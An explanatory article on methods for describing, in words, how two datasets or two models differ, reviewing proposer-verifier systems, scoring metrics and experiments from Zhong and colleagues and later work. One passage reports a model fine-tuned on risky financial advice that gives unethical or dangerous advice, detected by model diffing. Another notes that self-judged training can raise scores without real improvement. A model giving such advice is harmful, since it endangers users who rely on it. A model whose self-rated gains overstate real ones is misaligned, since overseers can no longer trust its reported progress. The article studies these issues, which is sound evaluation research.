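# Describing the differences between two datasets or two models in words, from text to images and audio

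## What it means to describe a difference in words

Describing differences in natural language is a machine learning task in which a system receives two collections of data and returns a sentence about how they differ. Suppose each collection holds four reports of a happy moment. Group A contains "My daughter hugged me before school", "We cooked at my grandmother's house", "I finally fixed the bike" and "My son passed his driving test". Group B contains "My team won on Saturday", "I got a pay rise", "My brother came to visit" and "I ran ten kilometres without stopping". A good system returns "mentions family". This is the right answer even though it doesn't separate the groups perfectly, because it is true of three of the four sentences in group A and only one of the four in group B.

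Real collections are too big to compare by eye. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents 675 comparisons from business, politics, health and other fields, with about 17,000 texts in each collection on average. One compared happy moments reported by women with those reported by men, and the system returned "mentions children or family" for the women's moments.

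Each item in a collection is a sample, and samples come from a distribution, which is how often each kind of sample turns up. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) defined the task as finding a description that is more often true of samples from one distribution than of samples from another. Their running example compares texts that activate a particular artificial neuron with texts that do not, and the description is "is military-related".

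### What counts as a description

The simplest kind of description is a predicate, a phrase that is true or false of a single sample. For example, "mentions family" is true of "My daughter loves me" and false of "I'm going to school". "Is more likely to include slang" is not a predicate because it compares groups of texts, so a system has to change it to "includes slang" before anyone can check it against a single text.

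Some cases are harder to repair. When Zhong and colleagues compared reviews of American Airlines with reviews of Delta, their 2023 system produced the predicate "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". Taken literally, that can only be true of reviews of American, even if Delta's staff are just as unfriendly, so the useful predicate leaves out the airline's name.

Human judgment settles whether a predicate is true. The 2022 paper took a majority vote among crowdworkers, while the 2023 paper asked three crowdworkers how certain they were and averaged their answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither method removes the vagueness of ordinary language. For example, it is unclear whether "I woke up this morning" satisfies "mentions people".

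### Proposing and checking

Most systems split the work between two models. A proposer reads a few samples from each side and suggests candidate descriptions. A verifier, which some papers call a validator or a ranker, then checks each candidate on many more samples.

The division between proposer and verifier began as a way around a limit on input length. GPT-3, the language model used as the proposer in 2022, could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so Zhong and colleagues showed it five samples from each side. Because five samples can easily share something by accident, their verifier tested every candidate on 400 random pairs of samples. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same division to images with a system named VisDiff, whose proposer works from captions of twenty images from each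 set and whose verifier tests candidates on all the images in both sets.

Newer models can read far more at once, but researchers still use the division, as in *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026). One reason to keep it is that checking a description is easier than thinking of one. The 2023 text paper used this principle to train a proposer on its own best suggestions.

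The amount of training the models need has changed more. The 2022 system used fine-tuned models as both proposer and verifier, meaning existing models trained further on a smaller, specific dataset. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) simply prompted GPT-4o to list the differences between two chatbots' answers.

Some verifiers give a yes-or-no answer. VisDiff's verifier instead scores how well a description fits an image by comparing their embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text or an image, so that items with similar content get similar numbers. The closer the two embeddings are, the higher the score.

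When comparing chatbots, the verifier is usually an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. These judges have biases, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. VibeCheck runs each judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and counts the result as a tie if the verdict changes. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, treat the judge's verdicts as noisy measurements and hide from it which model wrote the text.

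A description may fit only the samples that suggested it. To catch this, researchers test descriptions on held-out data, which is not used to produce them. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues split every collection in half, showed the system one half, and tested the descriptions on the other, using a significance test to rule out differences that chance alone could produce. Pope and colleagues split their data by prompt, so that answers to the same question never appear in both parts.

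### Turning two models into two datasets

To compare two models, researchers usually give both the same prompts and collect their answers, which gives them a set of samples from each model. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations between people and chatbots, and tested the resulting descriptions on 500 others. The two models can come from rival companies, or they can be one model before and after fine-tuning. The models can also be image generators. Dunlap and colleagues gave the same prompts to two versions of Stable Diffusion and compared the pictures.

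The two models' prompts have to match. If one chatbot received cooking questions and the other received legal ones, "lists ingredients" would separate their answers almost perfectly without identifying any difference between the chatbots themselves. Pope and colleagues also group related prompts, so that each comparison stays within one topic and a description has to hold across several wordings of it. Even with matched prompts, if none of them brings out a difference, that difference will be missing from both collections of answers, and as Kempf and colleagues point out, no method that works from outputs alone can recover it.

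Another way to compare two models is to take inputs with known answers and describe how the ones that only the first model gets right differ from the rest. VisDiff did this with two image classifiers, CLIP and ResNet, by comparing the images that only CLIP labelled correctly with all the other images. The resulting descriptions included "close-ups of everyday objects" and "brands and specific product labeling". These descriptions are about images, but they show the user where CLIP has the advantage over ResNet.

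### Two sets are not two items

Describing how two photographs differ is an older problem, known as difference captioning. Dunlap and colleagues coined "set difference captioning" for describing how two sets of images differ. This is a different problem because two images can differ in many ways that their sets do not. One street photograph might have a red van and another might show rain, even if vans and rain are equally common in the collections they came from.

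Describing every pair and adding up the results doesn't help much either. Two sets of 1,000 images make a million cross-pairs, and Truetsch and colleagues object that describing them all would be very expensive and would produce a mass of fragmentary descriptions. Chatbot answers are a partial exception because answers to the same prompt are already paired, so a thousand prompts give only a thousand pairs. Kempf and colleagues have a language model note the differences within each pair, but they then group the notes and keep only the differences that recur.

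Truetsch and colleagues, who work with footage from self-driving cars, argue against describing each set separately and then comparing the summaries, because a description of one set by itself is either trivial ("there are cars") or endless. The other set provides the standard for deciding what is worth mentioning.

### What word counts and classifiers already offered

People compared collections of text long before language models could describe them. Word counts show which words and phrases are typical of one collection. Topic models sort documents by theme and represent each theme as a list of words with their probabilities. A classifier, a model that assigns samples to categories, can learn to predict which collection a sample came from.

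These methods work well when single words distinguish the two sides. In the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues compared their system with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that weighs individual words. The word "yo" was enough to identify rap lyrics. Biblical scripture was harder to identify because its style depends mostly on sentence structure. Naive Bayes also doesn't take into account what the user wants to know. When the task was to find how the topics of an English collection and a German one differ, it returned "the" and "die", which separate the two collections but are useless as an answer.

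Larger classifiers are much better at telling collections apart, but it is no easier to see how they do it. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one to recognise which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time on held-out texts, where guessing would give 20%. To find out what the classifier relied on, the researchers altered the texts. Shuffling the words of each text hardly lowered the accuracy, so much of the signal lay in word choice. But accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model had rephrased or translated the texts, so word choice could not be all of it. To put the differences into words, the researchers used lists of characteristic phrases and descriptions written by a language model. According to these descriptions, for example, ChatGPT favours detailed, in-depth explanations, while Claude is more concise.

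Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off among ways of representing text in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Word counts are readable but ignore context, while ordinary embeddings capture context but are made of numbers that readers can't interpret individually. Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) similarly complain in *What is different between these datasets?* that statistical tests can show that data has changed, but knowing this is not enough to act on.

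A sentence can name an abstract property that no single word signals. It can also stay relevant to the user's question, if the proposer has access to that question. Its most important advantage is probably that it is a claim, which a person or another model can test on new samples and find to be wrong.

### Two scores and how they relate

Pairwise classification accuracy measures how well a description distinguishes A from B. It is the chance that a random sample from A is judged to fit the description better than a random sample from B. A worthless description scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Because the score compares two samples, it also works for descriptions such as "is longer in sentence length", which are not true or false of a single sentence.

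Zhong and colleagues, who introduced this score for the task in 2022, had to estimate it with a verifier that could be inconsistent. They asked it whether the sample from A fitted the description better than the sample from B, then swapped the two and asked again. A pair earned full credit for a "yes" followed by a "no", none for the reverse, and half if both answers were the same, because the verifier had then not told the samples apart.

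Validity, the score in the 2023 paper, is the share of samples in A for which a predicate is true minus the share in B. A predicate that is true of 40% of A and 25% of B has a validity of 0.15.

For yes/no predicates the two scores carry the same information. Take the 40% and 25% again and draw one sample from each side:

- The predicate is true of the A sample only with probability 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. The guess is right.
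- It is true of the B sample only with probability 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15. The guess is wrong.
- It is true of both or of neither with probability 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. This is a tie, and counts as half.

The pairwise score is 0.30 + 0.55/2 = 0.575, which is also 0.5 + 0.15/2. In general, if the predicate is true of a share *p* of A and a share *q* of B, the score is

*p*(1 − *q*) + ½[*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)] = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2,

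or one half plus half the validity.

The equation no longer holds exactly once the answers are graded. In the 2023 results, "discusses coronavirus-related topics" (news headlines from 2020 against 2019) and "references pop culture" (one cluster of Wikipedia texts against the rest) both had a validity of about 0.21, so the equation would give each a pairwise score of about 0.605. The paper also reports AUC, the chance that a random sample from one side gets a higher mark than a random sample from the other, with ties counted as half. The AUC was about 0.65 for the headlines and 0.73 for the Wikipedia cluster. AUC depends only on which mark is higher, so a small but consistent gap between the marks can raise AUC a lot while barely changing validity. VisDiff uses AUC for its embedding comparisons, where every answer is graded.

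Both scores also mix up how common a difference is with how reliable it is. Kempf and colleagues show this for paired chatbot answers. There, the counterpart of validity is the share of prompts on which a description picks out the right model minus the share on which it picks out the wrong one. A description that applies to a tenth of the prompts and is always right on those scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time.

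One of the models examined had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" applied to 3.4% of the test prompts and was right about which model it described every time, for a score of 0.034. The description that the model's answers were shorter applied to 82.6% of the prompts and was right in 94.2% of those cases, for a score of about 0.73. Ranking the findings by this score alone would put the length of the answers far above the dangerous advice.

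## Fine-tuning a language model to propose and check differences between texts

Computing the pairwise score properly requires paying people. Someone uses each description to guess which text came from which side, over 100 pairs of texts. Zhong and colleagues put the cost at about $10 per description in the slides for their 2022 work. At that price, scoring sixty candidates for a single comparison would cost about $600, and scoring every possible sentence is infeasible. So the researchers trained the proposer to suggest a short list and the verifier to check it in place of people.

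Both models are long out of date, but the experiments are still worth studying closely because they were designed to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of a good checker.

### Sixty candidates, ten texts at a time

GPT-3 works by continuing a text, so the prompt listed five samples from each group and ended with the unfinished sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". Whatever GPT-3 wrote next was the candidate description.

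Without constraints, GPT-3 would typically write descriptions like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, the second about group 0 as a whole, but the verifier could only handle one claim about individual texts. Zhong and colleagues therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut the output off at the first comma or full stop.

Five texts from each group is also a small sample. Suppose a predicate is true of 40% of one group and 25% of the other. If we draw five random texts from each, the predicate will be true of more texts from the first group only about 57% of the time. Otherwise, the proposer's samples show no difference or a difference in the wrong direction.

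To make good candidates more likely, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a smaller language model, for each comparison to predict which group a text came from. Some prompts used only the 5% of texts it classified most confidently, some used the top 20%, and some drew on all the texts. The texts classified most confidently show the contrast clearly but may be untypical, which is presumably why the researchers mixed the three levels. With ten random sets of texts at each level and two continuations for each set, they had 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidates.

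### Ranking the candidates

The verifier began as UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters. It received one text from each group, labelled sentence A and sentence B, and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" With *V* = 1 for "yes" and *V* = 0 for "no", the score for each pair, once the verifier has also answered with the texts swapped, is

½ [*V*(*s*, *x*₁, *x*₀) − *V*(*s*, *x*₀, *x*₁) + 1],

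where *s* is the description, *x*₁ is the text from the group it is meant to fit, and *x*₀ is the text from the other group.

Without the swap, a verifier that always answered "yes" would give every description a perfect score of 1. The swap would lower that score to 0.5, the same as guessing.

Scoring 60 candidates on 400 pairs each, with two questions per pair, takes 48,000 questions per comparison. A model can easily answer that many, but a team of annotators can't. Each candidate's average score has a standard error of at most 0.025, which is small enough to separate good candidates from bad ones but not to rank two that are nearly tied. The user saw the top five candidates.

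### Making training data when none existed

Neither GPT-3 nor UnifiedQA had been built for this task, and there was no collection of text groups with correct descriptions to train them on. Zhong and colleagues made one by starting from descriptions and producing texts to fit them.

They wrote ten descriptions, prompted GPT-3 with five at a time, and kept any new ones it generated until they had 302. Some were shallow, such as "contains the word 'yay' at the end of the sentence". Others were about topic ("loves school"), politics ("supports universal healthcare") or grammar ("is written in first person").

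GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each description. It could simply reuse the description's words, for example by writing "I love school" for "loves school", and a proposer trained on such texts could learn to solve its task by copying words. To prevent this, the researchers listed forbidden words for each description, so that GPT-3 had to write something more like "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot".

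The researchers also needed texts that did not fit each description. For a narrow description such as "talks about microwaves", they could use almost any text written for another description. A broad one such as "uses past tense" is true of many texts, so in such cases they wrote an opposing description, such as "uses future tense", and used its texts instead. These additions brought the pool to 352 descriptions. GPT-3 wrote 15 texts for each, more than 5,000 in all.

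Some of those texts did not fit their descriptions, so three crowdworkers judged each one, and a majority vote decided whether to keep it. When fewer than five texts remained for a description, the authors wrote more by hand.

The researchers fine-tuned the proposer and the verifier separately on the same material. The proposer received five texts that fitted a description and five that did not, and learned to produce the description. It saw each of the 302 descriptions only twice, with different texts each time, and the researchers kept the learning rate low so that it would not memorise them. The verifier received 30 pairs of texts for each description, and learned to answer "yes" when a pair came in one order and "no" when it was reversed. The researchers then averaged the verifier's fine-tuned weights with UnifiedQA's original ones to keep it reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

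The 300 fine-tuning examples probably taught GPT-3 what sort of answer to give, since so few can hardly teach a model much about language. Later models learn this from general training in following instructions, which helps explain why researchers could soon drop the fine-tuning step.

### The 54-task test

Zhong and colleagues tested the system on 54 existing classification tasks, covering topics, grammar, political stance and so on. In each task, some texts belong to a positive class and the rest do not. People had already written descriptions of the positive class, an average of 2.2 per task. Given only the texts, the system had to work out how the two classes differed.

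An automatic measure of similarity, BERTScore, put the five systems in the expected order but gave them all between 0.899 and 0.930, which is too close to be informative. So the authors graded all 1,350 descriptions by hand, without knowing which system had written which:

- **A**: mostly the same meaning as a human description ("is related to sports" for "is about sports").
- **B**: close but different ("is about sports team" for "is about sports").
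- **C**: correlated, with a different meaning ("there is an earthquake" for "people need shelter").
- **D**: unrelated.

A system's grade on a task was the best grade among its five descriptions.

| System | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large proposer (175 billion parameters), fine-tuned, with verifier | 31 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 41 (76%) |
| Smaller proposer (13 billion), fine-tuned, with verifier | 22 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 33 (61%) |
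| Smaller proposer, not fine-tuned, with verifier | 11 | 6 | 10 | 27 | 17 (31%) |
| Smaller proposer, not fine-tuned, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 6 | 44 | 4 (7%) |
| Fixed list of the training descriptions, with verifier | 5 | 5 | 21 | 23 | 10 (19%) |

The paper's main result is that performance rose from 7% to 61% with fine-tuning and re-ranking, and to 76% with the largest model. In the rise to 61%, adding the verifier alone took the smaller model from 4 tasks to 17, and fine-tuning the proposer then took it to 33. Both steps are statistically significant and similar in size.

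This doesn't show how much each change helps on its own, because nobody ran the fine-tuned proposer without the verifier. The paper gives limited resources as the reason. Reading the outputs showed that the fine-tuned proposer still sometimes repeated a training description or "ranted" about a single text, as in "contains the word 'turned', which indicates that the weather turned to a certain state". The verifier helped remove such candidates.

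The 31% result also involved some fine-tuning, because that system paired a proposer that had not been fine-tuned with a verifier that had. When the researchers tested verifiers separately, by giving them the human descriptions and asking them to tell the two classes apart, UnifiedQA did reasonably well without further training and better with it. Even the best verifier's accuracy was far below 1.

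A bigger gap in the evidence is that the table includes the 175-billion-parameter model only in its fine-tuned form. The 2022 results therefore show that fine-tuning helped a small proposer, but not whether it still helps a large one, which is what matters for anyone choosing a method now.

#### How good is 76%?

The 76% includes answers graded B, which range from fair ("is about science" where the human description was "is about math or science") to much weaker ("is about learning something new" for "contains a definition"). If only answers with the same meaning as the human description count, the best system succeeded on 31 of 54 tasks (57%) and the smaller fine-tuned one on 22 (41%).

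The figures also apply only if the user reads all five descriptions and recognises the best. On the top-ranked description alone, the best system earned an A on 13 tasks and the smaller one on 14. The larger model leads in exact answers only when lower-ranked descriptions are counted. On 18 tasks the best system had a correct description among its five but ranked a different one first, so the verifier was clearly a weak point.

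Two of the best system's six D grades were too harsh. They went to descriptions of film reviews and plot summaries that turned out to be more accurate than the human ones. The low grade was fair for "contains a word that rhymes with 'tree'", the system's closest answer for a set of questions that ask about an entity.

#### Was the proposer reciting its training data?

A fine-tuned model can seem capable when it is only repeating what it memorised, and many of the 302 training descriptions were similar in subject to those in the test. The last row of the table controls for this. The researchers replaced the proposer with the list of training descriptions and had the verifier choose the best five. If the fine-tuned proposer were only repeating memorised descriptions, this system should have done about as well.

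With the verifier, the fixed list succeeded on 10 tasks, compared with 33 for the smaller fine-tuned proposer, a difference that chance would almost never produce. It received 21 C grades because the verifier could usually find something on the list that correlated with the right answer, but the list seldom contained the right answer itself. Even so, the fixed list beat the small GPT-3 model without a verifier, 10 tasks to 4.

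The control rules out recitation, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning taught a general skill of finding patterns. *MatheMagic* (2025) ran a stricter test in mathematics. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to work out hidden rules from eight examples, then tested it on a type of rule left out of the training. The model succeeded only when the new rule was exceptionally simple, and otherwise it had memorised surface patterns.

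### One expert and ten clusters

Zhong and colleagues also compared their system with a person. They sorted 9,992 sentences from Wikipedia into 64 clusters of similar content and picked ten clusters at random. One of the authors, acting as the expert, read 20 sentences from each cluster and wrote a description of it. He then read the system's five descriptions and chose the best. The pairwise scores for his description and the one he chose came from crowdworkers' judgements.

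The system averaged 0.80 and the expert 0.77, but with ten clusters and one expert, a gap of 0.03 is too small to show that the system is better. The system also had human help, since the expert picked the best of the system's five answers. But the expert's own descriptions came from a quick reading of 20 sentences, which is about what a busy researcher would manage, so the system could save that researcher some work.

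### Training a model on its own best guesses

In their 2023 system, Zhong and colleagues prompted the proposer instead of fine-tuning it. They used a newer version of GPT-3 that could follow instructions and read up to 25 texts from each side. They still fine-tuned the verifier, an open model called Flan-T5, on 3,138 predicate-text pairs that crowdworkers had rated.

The researchers had considered training a proposer on descriptions written by people. To make the writing easier, they built an interface showing five representative texts from each side with the telling words highlighted. In a trial on 30 to 50 examples, they themselves wrote two to four valid descriptions for each pair of groups, while GPT-3 wrote four to six, though about a third of GPT-3's were variations on one another. GPT-3 found something people had missed in nearly all of the examples, while people found something GPT-3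 had missed in about a third. Because the human answers were hardly better than the model's, the researchers saw little to gain from training on them and gave up the idea.

That left the model's own output as a source of training data, and the 2022 paper had already sketched how this might work. Its appendix treats the search for a description *h* as a problem in probability:

*p*(*h* | texts, sides) ∝ *p*(*h*) × ∏ *p*(sideᵢ | textᵢ, *h*).

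A description is probable if it was plausible to begin with and predicts which dataset each text comes from. The verifier estimates the factors on the right side of the equation, while the proposer estimates the left side directly from a handful of texts. Because both models estimate parts of the same equation, the output of one can train the other without human labels.

In the 2023 experiment, the researchers tried a version of this on Flan-T5 because they could not fine-tune the GPT-3 model they were using. They reduced the problem to groups of four texts. In a simplified example, one group is "dog, cat, pig, cow", the other is "phone, laptop, desk, cup", and a good answer is "mentions an animal".

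Flan-T5 generated eight descriptions for each of 30,000 such mini-problems, then scored how well each description separated the two groups. The researchers kept the highest-scoring description for each problem as the target answer and fine-tuned Flan-T5 to produce it on the first attempt. They tested the fine-tuned model on mini-problems from 28 collections of text that they had left out of training.

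After training, the average validity of Flan-T5's descriptions rose from 0.22 to 0.37 when judged by Flan-T5 itself, but only from 0.07 to 0.10 when judged by crowdworkers. The gain measured by crowdworkers is statistically significant (*p* = 0.02), so the training did improve the descriptions, but this gain is only a fifth of the one measured by Flan-T5.

Part of that gap existed before training, when Flan-T5 already scored its descriptions about three times as high as people did. If that ratio had held, a rise of 0.15 in the model's scores would have matched a rise of about 0.05 in the human scores, which actually rose by 0.03. These numbers are small and rounded, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

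Its direction is what one would expect, though. When an unreliable judge repeatedly picks the best of eight descriptions, some of its picks are good and others are overrated. Training on those picks teaches the proposer to write more of both. The proposer and the judge were also the same model, so they were likely to misread the same texts in the same way.

A rising score is unreliable evidence of improvement when it comes from the model that chose the training data. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives the same warning about a different task. Its reward gives partial credit for output that builds but fails verification, so the reward can rise even if the model gets no better at the original task.

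One response is to first train the judge to predict people's decisions, and to use separate data for each stage. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for explanations meant to help readers decide whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Even with explanations from strong models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), readers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The method trains a simulator of human decisions on 60% of its 4,520 texts, trains the explainer against that simulator on another 25%, and keeps the remaining 15% for the final test.

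### Choosing between prompting and training now

For most comparisons of texts, a researcher today should start by prompting a strong model both to propose differences and to check them. The case for prompting is clearer for checking. Jiang and colleagues ask a language model whether each document has a given property, tell it to answer "no" when unsure, and accept a difference if the property is more common on one side by more than 1%. A difference that small could arise by chance in a small collection, but the method needs no training data.

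The evidence on proposing differences is less direct. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested prompted methods on seven real tasks, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A model wrote hypotheses from labelled examples and research papers, then used them to classify new texts. On texts from a different source than the examples, the best combination was right 78.0% of the time, against 77.3% for a small Llama model fine-tuned on each task. On texts from the same source, the fine-tuned Llama was 8.7 points ahead.

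The Llama model was a classifier, which outputs a label and no description, so its 8.7-point lead doesn't show that trained proposers are better. The lead suggests that the written hypotheses left out some usable signal. Part of that signal was probably specific to the source, since the lead disappeared on texts from other sources.

Prompted models have weaknesses as proposers. Liu and colleagues tested four on synthetic data with known answers. The best model recovered 93.8% of the answers when a single feature decided the outcome, but no model recovered more than 38.8% when the rule combined features in more complex ways. The models also relied on prior knowledge. When the researchers reversed familiar rules, so that a college admitted students with an F in maths, the models recovered on average less than 15% of the answers in the more complex versions. All four models date from 2024 or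 early 2025, so current ones may well do better.

Little evidence so far suggests that training a generator would fix this. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers made models moderately better at finding simple explanations for a set of observations. In *HypER*, Vasu, Basu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to build hypotheses from scientific papers. Training raised the model's score for grounding its hypotheses in evidence from 0.305 to 0.327.

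*Scattered Hypothesis Generation for Open-Ended Event Forecasting* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that suggests several possible future events at once. Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened, but a pair of datasets doesn't come with a list of correct differences. A proposer trained on such pairs would have to learn from a verifier's scores, and would run into the problem that Flan-T5 had. None of these three projects compares two collections of text, so they are only a rough guide to what a modern trained proposer could do.

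Improving the procedure around a prompted model has produced larger gains. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to propose a hypothesis and another to design and run statistical tests of it. The first agent then revises the hypothesis based on the results. Data scientists who reviewed the output judged fewer than 5% of the findings to be false, compared with 20–25% for earlier methods.

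One false finding from the earlier methods was that the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" marks a Republican speaker in the US Congress. The phrase is associated with whichever party holds the majority, so the pattern reverses in other sessions. A better-trained proposer could easily have produced the same error, because the phrase did separate the two sets of speeches.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) has language models compare items two at a time and give reasons, then combines the reasons statistically. This recovered the relevant features significantly better than asking a model for them in a single request, even when that model was GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

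Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, reach a similar result without training the language model. They build on a method that instead trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits each text's embedding into many features, only a few of which are active for any one text. A regression over the whole collection selects the features that best separate the two sides, and a prompted language model then describes each one in words.

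In their test on summaries of US bills, the researchers planted known differences and scored how closely each method's descriptions matched them, from 0 to 1. Direct prompting scored 0.32 and the autoencoder method 0.56. When the relevant topics became rarer on one side, the scores fell to 0.07 and 0.39. A version that gave equal weight to rare topics scored 0.73, but the researchers had to specify the topics. Direct prompting probably does badly here because a few sampled texts are unlikely to contain a rare difference, and fine-tuning the proposer would not change that.

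A generator can also learn from stored feedback on its earlier hypotheses. In *HypoForge* (2026), a second model compares the generator's hypotheses with ones written by people, and the system turns the feedback into reusable advice, such as which variables to choose and which common failures to avoid. This advice accumulates, and the generator uses it in later rounds.

Fine-tuning still makes sense when a prompted model is unavailable or can't take in the relevant evidence. In 2022, Zhong and colleagues could not share their best proposer because it ran on OpenAI's servers under their own account. As a replacement, they fine-tuned T5, an open model, on their own data and a large set of general instructions. Anyone could download and run the new proposer, and it seemed roughly as good, though they did not test this rigorously.

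The other case is when the evidence is not text, such as a feature inside a neural network. A feature of this kind is a direction in the network's internal activity, which can't be pasted into an ordinary prompt. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) describes models fine-tuned to say in words what such features respond to. The trained models could describe features that had not appeared in their training, and this ability relied on their privileged access to the internals they were describing.

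## Asking a specific question and testing the answers on held-out text

The 2022 system received two groups of texts and no question, so it described whatever separated them best, which often isn't what the user wants to know. Suppose a student compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to find out which writing style earns good marks. "Achieves a higher score" separates the groups perfectly, but only because the student sorted the essays by score. "Argues for abortion" may also separate them well if many of the good essays were on that subject, but it isn't about style. "Writes in first person" would answer the question, even if it fitted only slightly more of the good essays than the bad ones.

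In 2023, Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by adding the user's goal to the proposer's prompt. The user explains where the texts come from, how the two groups came about, who is asking, and what property they want to understand. The proposer takes this explanation and a sample of texts from each group, and lists candidate descriptions. The researchers repeat this step with other samples until they have 60 candidates. They choose the samples so that no single word is much more common in one group, because the proposer would otherwise suggest descriptions like "uses the word 'hey'", which a word count could find.

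A description now has to be relevant to the goal as well as valid. Raters score relevance from 0 to 2. In the essay example, "writes in first person" scores 2 and "argues for abortion" scores 0. "Uses the word 'I'" scores 1 because it suggests a writing style but isn't quite one itself.

### SynD5: a right answer and a tempting wrong one

To test whether the proposer used the goal, the researchers needed comparisons with known answers, so they built a collection of 300 called SynD5. Language models wrote 54,000 texts for it from specifications such as a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. Every text had a topic, a genre and a language, and in each comparison the two groups differed in two of the three. In one example, group A is about sport, group B is about art, and the user asks how the topics differ. But group A is also entirely in English and group B entirely in French.

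The language difference is a deliberate distractor. It holds for every text, while the topic difference holds for 60%, 80% or 100% of them, so the wrong answer is often more valid than the right one. The system gives one answer per comparison, which counts as correct only if another model, Claude v1.3, judges that it means the same as the planted difference.

| Set-up | GPT-4 as proposer | GPT-3 as proposer |
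|---|---|---|
| Goal and verifier | 27% | 12% |
| Verifier only | 15% | 2% |
| Goal only | 8% | 4% |
| Neither | 5% | 1% |

Without a verifier, the system picked one of its candidates at random.

Adding the goal helps much more when there is also a verifier. With GPT-4, it gains 3 points without a verifier and 12 with one. This is probably because the verifier isn't given the goal and ranks candidates by validity alone, so an irrelevant candidate such as "is in English" will usually rank first if it is on the list. The goal makes the proposer less likely to suggest such candidates, and the verifier can then pick the best of the relevant ones.

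The 27% score is low partly because the marking is strict. For example, "is about sports" doesn't count when the planted topic is a sports team recruiting new members. If related answers count too, the best set-up scores 53% with the goal and 43% without it, so the goal makes less of a difference. The researchers also built a version from *New York Times* articles, which vary in topic and location. On this version, GPT-4 scored 55% with both aids and 16% with neither. GPT-3.5, a cheaper and weaker model, did about as well as GPT-4 as the proposer on both versions.

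Each group in SynD5 has only ten texts, few enough for the proposer to read them all. The test can therefore measure whether a system answers the question it was asked, but not whether the answer holds for texts the proposer hasn't read.

### OpenD5: 675 real questions

For more realistic cases, Zhong and colleagues spent nine months collecting the 675 comparisons they call OpenD5. Of these, 278 come from the social sciences, 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning, 87 from business and 10 from health. The comparisons include Drake's lyrics against Kanye West's, lies against honest messages in the board game Diplomacy, and doctors' notes on patients with and without pneumonia. Nobody knows the right answers in advance, so the researchers could only judge the system's answers.

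To measure relevance, they sampled four candidates for each of 100 comparisons, two that GPT-3 had written with the goal and two without. Three of the researchers rated all 400 without knowing which had been written with the goal. They rated 79% of the candidates written with the goal as fully relevant and 12% as irrelevant, compared with 52% and 32% of those written without it.

All the raters gave higher average scores with the goal, but the size of the improvement is less certain because it depends on who did the rating. On the scale from 0 to 2, the researchers' average rose from 1.20 to 1.68, GPT-4's from 1.12 to 1.49, and the crowdworkers' only from 1.44 to 1.56. The crowdworkers' ratings barely correlated with the researchers' (0.10), and the researchers suspected the crowdworkers of being careless. The researchers rated blind, but they were rating their own system.

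Putting instructions in the prompt has limits. In their test on US bills, Xu and colleagues also labelled each text in the prompt with its topic. At best, this raised the prompted model's score from 0.32 to 0.33, and the labels gave no consistent benefit with GPT-5.4 either. A goal can specify which kind of difference to look for, but the proposer still has to find it in the few texts it reads.

### From single judgements to a p-value

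Once the 60 candidates exist, the verifier reads one text and one predicate at a time and returns *T*′(*h*, *x*), its certainty from 0 to 1 that predicate *h* is true of text *x*. The estimated validity uses these certainties in place of yes-or-no answers:

*V*′(*h*) = mean of *T*′(*h*, *x*) over A − mean of *T*′(*h*, *x*) over B.

The next step is a one-sided t-test. It gives the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the predicate were really no more common in A than in B. This probability is the p-value, and it depends on how large the difference is compared with its standard error:

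*t* = *V*′ / √(*s*²_A/*n*_A + *s*²_B/*n*_B),

where *n* is the number of texts on each side and *s*² is the variance of the verifier's answers.

A predicate with yes-or-no answers might be true of 40% of A and 25% of B. With 100 texts from each side, the standard error is about 0.065, so *t* is 0.15/0.065 = 2.3 and the p-value is about 0.01. With 1,000 texts from each side, *t* is about 7.3 and the p-value is far below one in a billion.

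A small difference can therefore have a tiny p-value. Half of an average OpenD5 collection is about 8,500 texts. At that size, a predicate true of roughly 30% of the texts needs a gap of little more than two percentage points to reach a p-value of 0.001. Users should also check the validity and decide whether a gap of that size matters to them.

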